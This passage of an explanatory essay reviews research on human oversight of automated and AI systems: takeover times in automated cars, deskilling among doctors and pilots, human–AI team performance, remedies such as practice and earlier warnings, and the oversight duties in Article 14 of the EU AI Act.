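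Automation can also hide a problem until it is serious. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated with the rudder, so the pilot didn't notice. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet, and the crew recovered it seconds before it would have hit the Pacific. For this reason, Bainbridge had recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

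In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated the rank correlation between the amount of automation and the results. A positive correlation means that the result tended to rise with more automation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
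|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help in normal operation and to make failures worse. The workload result is the least certain and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) also reports mixed findings for partly automated cars. In some of the studies it reviewed, drivers' workload was about the same as in manual driving.

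Performance after a failure seemed to suffer most when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the grocery shop, the first kind of program would show the manager a forecast, and the second would decide the order. For the six experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of them measured that performance, so the exact figure means little.

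The correlations also measure how consistently performance fell, not how far. Five of the nine experiments that tested a failure found worse performance with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from the simple ones that researchers can study in a laboratory.

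### How quickly drivers take over

There is much more data on how quickly drivers take over cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies that had a total of 4,556 participants. Takeover time was the time from an alert or a critical event to the driver's first braking, steering or button press.

The average was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 76 metres. But the averages for different groups of drivers ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study:

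| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the deadline | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 |
| Having closed eyes before the alert | +1.19 |
| Doing a visual task with free hands | +0.29 |
| Being able to anticipate the alert | −0.54 |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 |
| Hearing an alert instead of only seeing one | −1.41 |

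The figures for closed eyes, anticipation and sound each come from five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age, perhaps because older drivers react more slowly but are also more cautious.

The first row shows why a short takeover time isn't necessarily good. The studies measured how soon people acted but not how well. Drivers with more time may check their mirrors or adjust their position before they take control, while drivers in an emergency may grab the wheel and swerve.

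The averages also don't show the slowest drivers' times, which matter most for safety. Suppose takeover times have a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.2, and follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. About seven drivers in 1,000 would then need more than seven seconds, a common warning time in experiments. The true share could be higher, because studies generally excluded drivers who never responded from their averages. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people may feel less urgency in a simulator.

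These results support P5 for an alert driver who gets a clear warning. They don't show that she could take over safely after two hours of watching films, or that she would notice a fault that triggered no alert.

### Remote operators and several machines at once

A driver in the car can look up and see the road, but a remote assistant who connects to a stopped taxi has to work out where it is, what is around it and what it was doing before it stopped. Bainbridge describes plant operators taking 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the process before they take control, and the remote assistant has had none of that time. Takeover times from simulators are therefore probably too short for remote staff, even without counting any wait for a staff member to become free.

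Two of the experiments in Onnasch and colleagues' analysis are closer to this kind of work. In one, Cummings and a colleague studied how operators schedule the work of several unmanned aircraft. In the other, Air Force personnel planned routes for unmanned aircraft. Neither found that awareness declined with more automation, which counts against a simple version of Bainbridge's argument. But in the route-planning experiment, more automation made routine performance worse. Neither experiment measured how well people took over after a failure.

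Bainbridge pointed out that a person can't check a computer's decisions in real time if it makes them faster than she can and considers more factors. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Even that may be hard for someone supervising several AI agents, because their results may include contracts, emails and computer programs, and reading them all could take her as long as doing the work. She might then approve most of them without a proper check, and she would know little about the work if she had to take over.

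### Skill loss among doctors and pilots

Bainbridge's claim about fading skills is hard to test because few organisations measure how well their staff work without the machine. Colonoscopy is an exception. A doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without AI in the three months after.

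*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

The missed growths may have been mostly less dangerous ones. The Hospitalist reports that, among patients with at least one adenoma, doctors found an average of 0.22 advanced adenomas before and 0.28 after. Averaged over all patients, both figures come to about six per 100 examinations. The numbers are small, but they don't suggest that doctors became worse at finding the most worrying growths.

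*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that nobody assigned doctors to AI at random. The patients, the season or a longer trend could explain some of the fall in detection. But the result held after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and detection fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have searched less carefully because they were used to the software pointing things out, which would probably be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

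Later evidence is less worrying. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of screening technology, calls the findings on deskilling inconsistent. It cites a prospective trial that followed doctors over time and found they became neither better nor worse. The Polish result is a reason to keep measuring how doctors perform without AI, but it doesn't establish that AI generally erodes their skills.

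Some piloting skills seem to fade more than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

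This finding partly corrects Bainbridge, who expected physical control to deteriorate too. It also weakens Sheffi's argument, because a disruption mostly calls for diagnosis and planning. A warehouse worker will still be able to lift a box after five years with a picking robot, but a planner may no longer remember how to build a delivery schedule from scratch.

### When people and AI decide together

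If full takeover is risky, a company might keep a person and a machine working together all the time. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

On average, people and AI working together beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23. The main predictor of the result was which of them performed better alone. When people were better, working with the AI improved on their performance by about 0.46 standard deviations, and when the AI was better, adding a person worsened its performance by about 0.54.

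In one of the experiments, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when to trust the machine.

People and AI together did worse at making decisions than the better of the two alone. Results were more promising for creating content, such as text or images, but only about a tenth of the comparisons involved this kind of task. Explaining the AI's answer to people, or telling them how confident it was, made no clear difference.

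The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, adding a person now does harm in more cases than it did then. But most of these experiments didn't test a change in conditions, which is when a second opinion should be most valuable. Suppose the success rates are as follows:

| | Ordinary conditions | Disruption |
|---|---|---|
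| AI alone | 90% | 50% |
| Person alone | 75% | 75% |
| Both together | 85% | 70% |

The combination isn't the best choice in either column, but if nobody can tell which conditions apply, it beats the AI alone once disruptions make up more than a fifth of cases. Below that share, the company loses more on ordinary days than it gains during disruptions, unless mistakes during a disruption are much more expensive.

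### Practice, warning and a share of the work

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practice in a simulator. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a version of this in a flight simulation with three half-hour sessions. Participants flew and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines, and had to notice when it missed a fault.

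For the first 40 minutes, all groups detected few of these failures. Some participants then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed, and afterwards they detected significantly more failures than those who had used the automation throughout. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the benefit probably came from renewed attention. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, drivers also took over one second faster after having done it once, which suggests even one rehearsal helps.

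Earlier warnings help too, up to a point. In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds to avoid an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds acted sooner, but they braked more and had less time to check their blind spots. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers of its automated cars ten seconds.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) proposes adjusting how early the warning comes to suit the driver. In its simulator experiment, 57 people each took over nine times, with seven seconds' warning before they would have hit an obstacle at 100 km/h. Nobody crashed, but drivers braked harder and felt less safe in heavier traffic. Performance was best when drivers had five or six seconds left after their first response. Drivers who took two seconds to respond typically wanted about 7.9 seconds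 of warning, and those who took five wanted about 10.4.

The five-to-six-second result is weaker evidence for longer warnings than it seems, because every driver had the same seven seconds. Those with five or six seconds left had responded within two. They may have done better because they were more alert or more skilled, so giving slow drivers extra time might not have the same effect. Liang and colleagues did not test their adjustable warning on drivers.

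A third remedy is to keep people in part of the task. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre, with ten different divisions of work between person and computer. In normal operation, participants dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), which seems to be a fuller report of the same experiment, found that people recovered less well from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them.

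Pilots in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) responded faster in a monitoring task when the computer found the target and they decided when to release the weapon than they did under full automation. Together with Onnasch and colleagues' results, this favours leaving people some of the decisions and some of the actions. A company that does this gives up part of the routine performance it bought the automation for. That is probably a bad trade for forecasting bread sales, but it may be a good one for an aircraft or a power station.

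Earlier warning can't help with faults the system doesn't detect, such as the Waymo cars' failure to recognise closed freeway lanes. Manual practice is more useful for such faults, because it improved people's ability to notice a fault the machine had missed.

### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

European law turns some of these questions into legal duties. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

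- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected results;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or to ignore, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

These duties apply as far as they are appropriate and proportionate. Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

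High-risk uses include choosing job applicants, assessing people's credit and controlling safety in road traffic or electricity supply. A program that forecasts sales or orders stock would not normally qualify, and cars mostly come under separate vehicle rules. Article 14 therefore covers few of the systems in Sheffi's examples.

The Act passed in 2024 with a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, and August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Companies can find the date that now applies to their system in the amended text.

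The demand to watch for faults is the hardest to reconcile with the experiments. Bainbridge thought that people could not do this for long without automatic alarms, and participants in the flight simulation missed most failures within the first 40 minutes. Article 14 requires suitable tools for the overseer, which could include alarms, but it does not limit how long the overseer may watch or how many systems at once. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

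The power to override can also do harm. In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, people made results worse on average when the AI was better at the task than they were. An overseer can have all the powers in Article 14 and still use them badly. Being aware of over-reliance may help, but the remedies with measured benefits changed what people did by giving them practice, earlier warnings or a share of the work.

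A stop button works well only if stopping is safe. A company can pause a program that ranks job applicants while someone reads the applications, but the controls of a power grid have to keep running, so somebody must be ready to operate them. The Act's training requirement could cover this if companies interpret it as requiring regular practice, not just a course when an employee starts.

Companies could test their oversight by planting known faults and counting how many the overseer catches. Bainbridge warned against raising the failure rate of a working system, because operators would stop trusting it. Planting the faults in a simulator or a copy of the system would avoid that problem, and would also let companies measure how long the overseer takes to notice a fault and whether her correction helps.
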